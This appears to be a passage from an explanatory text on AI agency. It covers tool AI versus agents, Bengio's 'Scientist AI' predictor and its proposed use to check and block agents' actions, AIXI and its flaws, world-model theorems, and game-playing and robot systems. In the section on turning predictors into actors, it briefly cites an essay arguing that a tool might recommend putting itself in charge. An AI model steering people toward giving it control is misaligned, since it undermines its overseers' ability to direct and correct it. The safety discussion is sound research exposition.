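Imitation also fails when the expert acts on information that the learner lacks. A network that copied the hospital's doctors without seeing severity would treat a random half of its patients. Because 80% of treated patients in the records were severe cases, the network would then predict as if each patient it had treated was probably a severe case, even though its choice had nothing to do with severity. Ortega and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues discuss, concluded that demonstrations alone are not enough in general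 for problems of this kind.

The simulated worlds were also tiny, and the expert was nearly perfect. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kosoy and colleagues in which plain imitation did poorly at a related task. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more reliable strategies. Developers of later language models usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, so those models are not a clean test of how far passive learning can go.

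### Could a general system only answer questions?

A machine might not need to act if people could act for it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building this kind of "tool" as an alternative to autonomous general AI. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, change or ignore. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given their data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user.

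Karnofsky thought that general AI could work this way, and that people should expect it to by default because nearly all software already did. He also thought it would be much safer, since a program that only displays its calculations has no reason to mislead anyone. He addressed the objection that a tool would need to act to gather data, replying that it could treat its existing data as fixed and tell its users what else was worth collecting. The retrospective *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarises an early reply from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that tool AI would be hard to build and was not obviously how general AI would or should develop.

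Gwern gives two reasons why tools would tend to lose out to agents, one of them economic. If a person approving each decision takes up half the total time, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games.

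Gwern's other reason, which bears more directly on intelligence, is that a system that chooses its own data can learn faster, even if the data is used only to improve its predictions. Suppose every message has a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and messages above some unknown cut-off are spam. A learner that receives labels for random messages needs roughly a thousand labels to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. A learner that can choose the score of each message it gets labeled needs only ten, because each label halves the range where the cut-off could be. Gwern's real example is AlphaGo, which began by predicting the moves in records of human games and became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that were not in the records.

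Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This is true given enough training, but it doesn't show how large an agent's advantage is or whether it justifies building one. As late as 2023, Lampinen and colleagues wrote that language models do the vast majority of their learning in the passive phase. This supports Karnofsky's view, at least about acquiring knowledge. His prediction of how people would use that knowledge was less accurate, because developers have since turned the same kinds of model into agents.

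### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led the most developed attempt to keep a very capable predictor from becoming an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have intelligence but very little ability to affect the world and no goal-directedness. One component would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. Like Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of prediction, the system would weigh competing explanations without committing to one too early.

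They use "goal-directedness" to mean a preference for one outcome over another. On their account, a spam filter with the ordinary loss has no such preference, because the loss is lowest when the filter reports the true frequency. A filter whose loss counts errors on genuine mail twice does have a preference. In the earlier example, where 70% of messages with the word "prize" are spam, its loss would be lowest at about 54%, so its output would no longer be an estimate of the true frequency.

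A Scientist AI would also have to distinguish what is true from what people write. An ordinary language model that has read "AI will never surpass humans" learns that someone might write that sentence, but the sentence may still be false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of the design, proposes rewriting most training text as reports that a particular source made a claim. The system then treats the truth of the claim as a separate unknown and estimates its probability.

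The 2026 design excludes any training signal that depends on what a prediction causes after release. This rules out the kind of reward used to train a recommender by reinforcement learning, but the system could still forecast the effects of its own answers. Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if released. If a forecast of a bank run would start one and a forecast of calm would prevent it, accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues would leave that choice to separate software with explicit rules that people can inspect.

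One intended use of a predictor is to check agents' proposed actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and the surrounding system could block the patch if the risk of harm was too high.

This case is still largely theoretical. The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm through coordinated errors. It does not provide a finished method for rewriting the training text, and its guarantees do not cover agents that people build on top of the predictor. A Scientist AI would also face the problem in the hospital's records. It could recommend a randomised trial, and perhaps design a very good one, but doctors or some other agent would have to carry it out.

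### Turning a predictor into an actor

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn their predictor into an agent, even by accident. The user would need only a short program, much like the harness of a language-model agent, that repeatedly queries the predictor for the next action of an agent with a certain goal, given the record so far, and carries out that action. The predictor's weights would then define a policy, a = π_w(h), although nobody had changed them.

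The essay *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool might recommend putting itself in charge. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal, and it is the most capable resource available, that may well be the best plan.

So a predictor could be general by breadth if the tasks were all questions, and a small amount of software would let it attempt tasks that aren't questions. But it might choose badly. Suppose a hospital connects its prescriptions to a predictor trained on the 200 records without the severity column. For each patient, a program gets the predicted probability of recovery with and without treatment, then picks the option with the higher figure. The predictions are 58% with treatment and 70% without, so the program withholds treatment from everybody. If half the new patients are severe cases, as before, only 55% of all the new patients recover, whereas 70% would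 have recovered with treatment.

With fixed weights, the program would repeat this mistake indefinitely. If it retrained the predictor on both the old and new records, the estimate for untreated patients would gradually fall, reaching 58% after 400 new patients. Soon afterwards, the program would start treating all patients, find that 70% recovered, and keep treating everyone. By acting on its predictions, it would have produced data that the original records lacked because of the doctors' choices. However, about 60 fewer patients would have recovered than if it had treated everyone from the start.

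## How theory joins prediction and choice

The hospital program in the last example had a predictor and a rule for choosing, but the rule left out what the program could learn by treating someone. Mathematicians have studied prediction and choice separately. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter observes in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* that sequential decision theory suits active agents in known environments, while Solomonoff induction suits passive prediction of unknown ones. In 2000 Hutter combined them in AIXI, a formula for an agent that learns about its environment while acting in it. Nobody can build AIXI, but the formula shows precisely how to combine prediction and choice.

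### Choosing in a known environment

Sequential decision theory gives the best course of action for an agent that knows the probability of each result of each action. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a standard test problem in which one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and earns 10 if it finds the gold. It can also listen, for a penalty of 1 point, which indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

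If the agent opens a door at once, its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100, or −45. If it listens once and trusts what it hears, its expected reward is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 − 1, or −7.5. Two reports that agree are right 97% of the time, so opening the other door then has an expected reward of about 6.7 points. An agent that listens twice at a time until both reports in a pair agree needs about 2.7 listens on average and earns about 4 points overall.

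This agent gathers information because its calculation includes later actions that depend on what it hears. In general, suppose that at each step k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. It cares about rewards up to some last step m, called the horizon. To choose its next action, it computes

max over aₖ, Σ over oₖrₖ, … , max over aₘ, Σ over oₘrₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × μ

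where μ is the probability of the whole sequence of observations and rewards, given the actions. The agent can pick its actions, so the formula takes the best one (max). It can't pick the results, so the formula adds them up weighted by their probabilities (Σ). The two alternate because the agent will see each result before it has to choose again.

All of this depends on knowing μ. The agent in the tiger problem didn't know where the tiger was, but it knew that listening was 85% reliable and what the rewards and penalties for opening each door were. It couldn't have started the calculation without those numbers.

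### Predicting an unknown environment

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, starts without such numbers. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program ℓ bits long gets an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards any program whose output contradicts the data, then predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

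Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 01 three times, then only 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the next digit is predicted to be 0 with probability 8/9. If the next digit is 1, only the longer program still fits, and later predictions are based on it alone. The real method does this with infinitely many programs.

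Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the idea to two old principles that seem to conflict. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff kept every consistent theory but gave the simpler ones more weight. If some program generates the sequence without randomness, the number of wrong predictions his method makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Switching to a different programming language changes this limit only by a constant.

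The guarantee covers prediction, where the predictor's actions don't affect the outcome. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The choice doesn't affect the weather, so a good forecast is enough to decide. But a doctor's choice of treatment affects what happens next, since a wrong choice may kill the patient.

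### The AIXI equation

AIXI keeps the decision formula and replaces the known probability μ with Solomonoff's weights. It chooses its next action by computing

max over aₖ, Σ over oₖrₖ, … , max over aₘ, Σ over oₘrₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each q is now a program for a whole environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and would also produce the future under consideration. The formula multiplies their combined weight by the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maximums then average over what the environment might do and pick the best action at each step, as before.

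The formula has no separate rules for learning or exploration. When AIXI observes something new, the programs that predicted otherwise drop out of the last sum, and its plans change accordingly. The formula favours an informative action whenever the information would raise later rewards by more than the immediate reward given up.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Other agents may still beat it in a particular environment. This weighted average is also a proposed measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

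### Two levers

A much smaller problem shows what combining prediction and choice adds. An agent has ten pulls on a machine with two levers. The first lever always pays 0.6. The second either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent considers both equally likely.

A planner with fixed beliefs values the second lever at 0.5 a pull, so it pulls the first lever ten times and gets 6.0. An agent that tries the second lever once and updates its beliefs gets 7.7 on average. Half the time the second lever pays 1, and the agent keeps pulling it for a total of 10. Otherwise the second lever pays nothing, and the agent switches to the first lever for the remaining nine pulls, for a total of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

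| Agent | Expected total from ten pulls |
|---|---|
| Plans with fixed beliefs | 6.0 |
| Updates its beliefs but considers only the next pull | 6.0 |
| Tries the second lever once but doesn't update | 5.9 |
| Tries the second lever once and updates | 7.7 |

The second agent in the table can learn but never does, because it always prefers the first lever and so never sees evidence about the second. The third agent gets the evidence and ignores it. Only an agent that plans to use what it will learn gains anything. A machine could therefore have a good learner and a good planner and still get 6.0 if the planner assumed beliefs would never change.

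With only one pull, exploring isn't worthwhile, because the second lever is worth 0.5 and the agent has no later pull in which to use what it learns. With two pulls, exploring is better, since the explorer expects 1.3 and the other planner expects 1.2. The choice also depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Over ten pulls, trying the second lever is worthwhile only if the agent gives it more than a 13% chance of paying. Over a hundred pulls, a chance of about 1.5% is enough.

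### What is wrong with AIXI

The most obvious problem with AIXI is that nobody can run it. Summing over all programs is impossible, partly because no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce more output. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, also describes a limited version that considers only agent programs up to l bits long, each running for at most t steps. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l, so programs of just 100 bits would multiply t by about 10³⁰. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that in general no algorithm can find AIXI's exact choice, even if it can revise its answer any number of times before settling. But such an algorithm can find a policy whose expected reward is as close to the best as desired.

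AIXI also depends heavily on its prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has seen anything. These weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. The choice of language has a limited effect on pure prediction but can determine how AIXI acts, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They constructed a language in which the agent starts out almost certain that departing from some arbitrary routine will reduce its reward to zero forever. While it follows the routine, everything it sees fits this belief, so it doesn't find out that the belief is false. It abandons the routine only when it expects almost no reward from continuing.

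If the routine is always to pull the first lever, this agent will do so for its whole life. Leike and Hutter give a stranger case, in which an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly but follows a routine that gets only one digit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the agent cared only about the next reward, the threat of later punishment wouldn't affect it, and it would predict well.

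The same trick undermines the measure of intelligence. With a suitable language, a policy of doing nothing can get almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter consider the languages in their proofs unnatural, and few people would choose one by accident. But Leike and Hutter know of no satisfactory definition of "natural" that would rule these languages out, so they conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of language. This seems a serious problem for AIXI as a definition of intelligence, but a smaller one for AIXI as an account of how the parts fit together, since any agent has to start with some assumptions.

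Even without a strange prior, AIXI may explore too little. Hutter had conjectured that it would eventually act optimally on average in any computable environment, but Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that it can be suboptimal. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of the actions it avoids. An agent that gives the second lever a 10% chance over ten pulls never tries it, so it never finds out whether the lever would have paid.

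Several remedies add exploration that AIXI wouldn't choose on its own. In Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent with the 10% belief would then sometimes pull the second lever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) uses knowledge-seeking agents as a source of extra exploration. These agents act to gain information, and they eventually learn their environment perfectly.

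More exploration isn't always better. Leike and Hutter note that one such agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. It can also pass the usual test of long-run optimality by falling into a trap, because every action is optimal once it can't escape or gain anything. AIXI's decision to stop exploring is reasonable given its beliefs, and it is hard to call that decision a mistake without an independent reason to think the beliefs are wrong.

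The formula also takes the reward as given. Hutter expected people to supply it, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The reward is easy to define for chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. For most work that people do, nobody knows how to write it down. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from maximizing a sum of rewards to a much wider class of goals, but someone still has to specify the goal.

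Finally, Hutter models AIXI and its environment as two separate machines that exchange messages, each with private memory that the other can't reach. A real robot's computer is part of the environment and can overheat, run out of power or be damaged by the robot's own actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" and contrasts them with agents that are smaller than their world and made of the same kind of parts. An agent inside its world can't hold a complete model of it, and may have to reason about itself or copies of itself. AIXI can't reason about itself or its copies even in principle, because it considers only computable environments and a world containing another AIXI wouldn't be computable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn these criticisms into theorems, using a variant of AIXI that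 also tries to predict its own actions.

### A version that runs

Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI-CTW. They replaced the sum over all programs with a method that predicts the next bit of input from the most recent bits, averaging over many possible rules and favouring simple ones. The system also samples possible futures at random rather than searching them all, and spends more time on the actions that look promising.

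They tested the agent on nine problems without telling it the rules. Eight were small, including the tiger problem, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and several mazes. The agent came close to optimal play on all eight, but only with a lot of experience and computing time. The tiger problem took 25,000 steps of experience and more than ten seconds of computing for each action, and the poker game took five million steps.

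Veness and colleagues tested how much planning contributed by keeping the agent's predictor but replacing its planner with one that chose only the next move carefully and imagined random moves after that. In a harder version of the tiger problem, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. Its average reward per step on this problem fell from 3.97 with the original planner to −0.97 with the weaker one. On most of the other problems, the weaker planner did about as well as the original. The researchers thought this was because their test problems depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning many steps ahead.

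The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the agent sensed only nearby walls, food by smell or line of sight, and ghosts in direct view. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent learned not to run into walls, to find food and to flee from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when chasing them is safe and earns a reward.

These results are modest, but they come from a single design whose learning and planning parts work on any stream of bits. The researchers did, however, adjust settings such as the planning horizon for each problem, and the agent learned each problem from scratch. They said it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Unlike AIXI, the agent did not work out when exploration was worthwhile, because that took too much computing. The researchers instead made it act at random some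 of the time while it was learning.

### Does a capable agent need a world model?

AIXI has a model of its environment because Hutter included one in the formula. An agent might instead learn which actions work without learning to predict anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could emerge from loops of sensing and acting without any internal representation. The steam governor fits his description well, as do many learning systems that their designers call model-free, although some game-playing programs learn explicit world models.

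Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one kind of general agent must contain a world model. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of these probabilities.

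The agent takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences, where achieving any one of them is enough. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's success rate can fall short of the best possible agent's by at most a fraction δ, called the maximum failure rate. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

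Write P for a true probability and P̂ for the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. For a result that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
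|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The top right figure is no constraint, since an estimate of 0.5 for a probability can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But the bottom right figure means that even an agent that falls 90% short of the best possible success rate must contain a fairly accurate model if it can handle goals with a thousand subgoals.

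The formula allows much larger errors for rare events, relative to their probability. If something happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 could be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. Such an agent could be very competent yet know almost nothing about unusual accidents.

### Reading predictions from choices

The proof is a method for extracting the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to find this figure without testing the door. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times in ten pushes, or it opens more than r times. The observer sets up the goal so that the robot's first action shows which way it has chosen.

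When r is 2, a good agent bets that the door will open more than twice, which is almost certain. When r is 9, it bets on at most nine openings. A perfect agent switches to the "at most" bet at r = 7, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times but only a 38% chance of opening more than seven. The observer divides 7 by the ten pushes to estimate that each push has a 0.7 chance of opening the door. Longer goals, with more pushes, would give a finer estimate.

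An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, the robot can make the wrong choice when r is 6 or 7 without breaking the assumed limit on failures, because the two options have fairly similar chances of success. At r = 5, the wrong choice would succeed only 15% of the time and the right one 85%, so making the wrong choice would break the limit. The same is true at r = 8. The switch must therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate must be between 0.6 and 0.8.

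The previous section described how a short program can turn a predictor into an actor. This method does the reverse, using only the actor's choices. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to achieve longer goals, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly as the theorem predicts, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. Such failures break the assumption that the failure rate is limited for every goal. The theorem's conclusion may therefore hold under weaker assumptions, but this was a very small test.

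The result doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose a robot wants a door to open on the very next push and can choose between two doors. It only needs to know which one is more likely to open. If it picks the left door, the chances could be 90% and 20%, or 6% and 5%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about any particular probability. The simple controller that halves its error at each step needs a model even less, since it has only one goal.

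The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is often cited as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that, under its assumptions, the controller must respond to each state in a fixed way. The theorem counts that response as a model, so even a controller that did the same thing in every state could count as having one. Under their own theorem, the agent must contain information that would let someone predict what happens next.

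### Agents that can't see everything

Real agents rarely see the full state of their environment, and many choose partly at random. In February 2026, Cifuentes extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because at exactly one half an agent could choose between two options by tossing a coin, and its choices would carry no information. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't randomise, choices between two sequences are enough to recover the model, whereas the original proof used goals that combined a very large number of sequences.

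The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as many times as the goal requires, though it may not know that it has achieved the goal. Its only real decision is at the start, when it must judge which of the two outcomes is more likely.

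If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in such a world could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Penalizing delay might also break the result, since wandering at random would no longer be the best approach. The extension therefore shows that the proof works under weaker assumptions, but it provides little evidence about how much a real agent with limited senses must know about what it can't see.

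### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that a general agent has a separate part that stores a world model. The information could be spread across all of a network's weights, and an observer might need to ask a great many questions to extract it. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. An agent could in principle look up the right action for every history and goal in a vast table, and an observer could still work out the probabilities from the table.

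The proof applies to a policy however the agent acquired it, so a system with a fixed policy can satisfy the theorem, and the theorem does not show that an agent must keep learning. It also assumes that the environment never changes, which removes one of the main reasons to learn while running. Richens and colleagues still expect some learning during use to be necessary in practice, because many real environments are too complicated to model well in advance.

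"General" here also means only that the agent must achieve many goals in one environment, which is closer to breadth than to efficiency in acquiring new skills. Adapting to a different environment takes more knowledge. Suppose two gauges in a factory always move together. An agent that can predict both readings after each of its actions can achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing whether one gauge drives the other. It would need that knowledge if someone disconnected one of them.

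## Programs that both learn and act, and why most stay narrow

Veness and colleagues built an agent that could both learn and plan, but it had to learn each of its nine problems from scratch. DeepMind's game programs combined the same two abilities using large neural networks, and several became far stronger than any human player. Each new program in the series needed less help from its designers than the one before, but a trained copy could usually still play only one game.

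### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, started with random moves and learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its two parts. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses the network to look ahead.

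The search ran 1,600 simulations before each move in training. A simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet, which the network then evaluates. At each position along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

P is the probability the network assigned to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions that followed the move. The first simulations mostly follow the network's probabilities. As N grows, U shrinks, and the search depends more on Q.

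Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but looking ahead reveals that A loses a group of stones. The search might spend 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B, which gives them new probabilities of 25% and 75%. AlphaGo Zero uses the new probabilities to choose its move, and later uses them again to train the network. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for each position is

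(z − v)² − (π₁ ln p₁ + π₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here v is the network's estimate of the result, z is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), p₁, p₂ and so on are the network's probabilities for each move, and π₁, π₂ and so on are the search's. The second part is the same loss that trains a spam filter, with the search's probabilities in place of labels from people. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from.

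After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

### What the gap between network and search measures

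The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. They used the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, to rate the network with and without the search.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
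| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | 5,185 |

The search added 2,130 points. If every 200 points triples the odds of winning, the full program would be favoured by more than 100,000 to 1 against its own network. The network alone would almost never win, though odds that long are impossible to check by playing games.

Both players have the same weights, so the gap measures how much AlphaGo Zero gained from searching for up to five seconds before each move, not how much search contributed to its learning. The network had learned from the results of millions of searches, which is probably why it played nearly as well without search as AlphaGo Fan did with it. Measuring that contribution would have required training another network without search.

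### From one game to many

AlphaGo Zero still had some features that suited only Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so the program could turn each training position into eight. Chess pawns move only forward, so this trick doesn't work in chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) made AlphaZero by removing this trick, allowing for draws, and using almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and, once fully trained, lost none of their 100 games.

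The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. This is true of the method, at least for board games, but Silver and colleagues trained "a separate instance" for each game, so the one trained on chess had learned nothing about Go. They also gave each instance the rules of its game, because its search used them to work out the position after each move.

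*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which no longer needed the rules because it learned a world model from its own play. The model turns the current position into a list of numbers, then predicts how those numbers would change after each possible move. It is trained only to make the numbers useful for predicting the reward, the best move and the eventual result, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board.

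MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and the same method also learned to play 57 Atari video games. One version, trained on 200 million frames per game (about 1,000 hours of play), had a median score of 731%, where a human tester's score is 100%. Looking ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go. In Atari, MuZero played well even when it used its network's first choice of move without looking ahead, and running more than about 100 simulations per move added almost nothing.

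The third version of Dreamer does no search when choosing a move. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how its three networks are trained together: a world model, a network that estimates how good a situation is, and a network that chooses actions. The last two learn from 16-step sequences that the world model generates, so the planning happens during training.

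The researchers ran Dreamer with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. This was difficult partly because settings that work when a success earns 1 point may fail when it earns 1,000. Dreamer's networks predict a compressed version of each number x, which is ln(x + 1) for positive numbers. This turns 1 into 0.7 and 1,000 into 6.9, so the two differ by a factor of only about ten.

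In Minecraft, every Dreamer agent learned to find diamonds without human examples within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at the game's normal speed. Players who already know the game well need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The researchers had made it easier for the agents to break blocks.

| Program | Main change | What the method learned | What one trained copy could do |
|---|---|---|---|
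| AlphaGo Zero | No human games | Go | Go |
| AlphaZero | No features specific to Go | Go, chess and shogi | One of the three |
| MuZero | No rules supplied for planning | The same three and 57 Atari games | One game |
| Dreamer | One group of settings | Over 150 tasks in eight domains | One task or domain |

Neither AlphaGo Zero's method nor the trained program was general. Later methods became steadily more general, but the trained programs did not. Training rewarded each program only for its play in one game, so it ended up with whichever weights improved that play. To try another game, the researchers started a new copy. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe this kind of learning as "outsourced" to human experts, who choose the data, the reward and the order of training. Hafner and colleagues left a single world model for many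 domains to future research.

### Transfer

Transfer is the use of what a system learned on one task to perform another. One way to measure it is to compare how much experience the system needs on the new task with and without the earlier training. If a program needs 1,000 hours to learn a game from scratch but only 100 after learning a similar game, transfer has saved 900 hours. Transfer can also make performance worse. For example, a British driver in France may look the wrong way at a junction out of habit.

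A program that starts every task with new weights has nothing to transfer. AIXI, by contrast, would need no special mechanism for transfer, because it uses its whole history to choose every action. Practical systems need a policy that covers many tasks. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, expresses this by making the task g an input to the policy, a = π(h, g), and looking for the policy that maximizes

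the average, over environments e and tasks g, of the expected total reward for task g in e

Each copy of AlphaZero is trained for one environment e and one goal g, whereas a generalist has to do well on average across many environments and goals, including some it hasn't encountered. Zhu adds that the body can vary too, since robots differ in their sensors and limbs. A robot could therefore face a new place, a new task or a new body, and doing well with one of these is only weak evidence that it will do well with the others.

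Gato was an early attempt to train one policy for many kinds of tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained it as a single network on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The network used the same weights for every task, and its input determined whether it produced words, button presses or joint movements.

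Gato's strengths were the opposite of AlphaZero's. The trained system could do many kinds of tasks, but it learned by imitating experts, so the method worked only where expert data existed. Learning 604 tasks together also might not make a system better prepared for a new one. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded from Gato's results that it did not fully benefit from sharing one network among its tasks.

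### Giving a passive learner a body

Most of the recent progress in transfer has come from robotics, where data is scarce and starting from scratch is expensive. A vision-language-action model is another example of a predictor turned into an actor. It first learns passively from images and text from the internet. Developers then train it further on records of robots at work, so that it predicts the robot's next movements from camera images, joint positions and a written instruction.

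Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. It combines a vision-language model of 4 billion weights with a smaller network that generates movements 50 steps at a time, which is one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these steps while the model computes the next group from newer images.

The training records include failures, which would normally teach a model to fail. Ai and colleagues avoided this by labelling each record with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the model, they request quality 5 and no mistakes. A separate world model also generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, so the main model only has to work out which movements would produce that scene. The world model was trained partly on videos of people, so its pictures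 can include knowledge missing from the robot recordings.

### How well robots cope with new tasks, bodies and homes

New tasks are still difficult. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a 2025 model from the same company, and found that it succeeded an average of 24% of the time on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Even on tasks it had been trained on, its success rate ranged from 100% for taking meat off a grill to zero for placing cups on a holder. *Zero-WAM* (2026) introduced a model that takes its instructions from a video of a person doing the task. After training on 43 simulated tasks, it succeeded 47% of the time on seven others, compared with 17% and 11% for two rival models.

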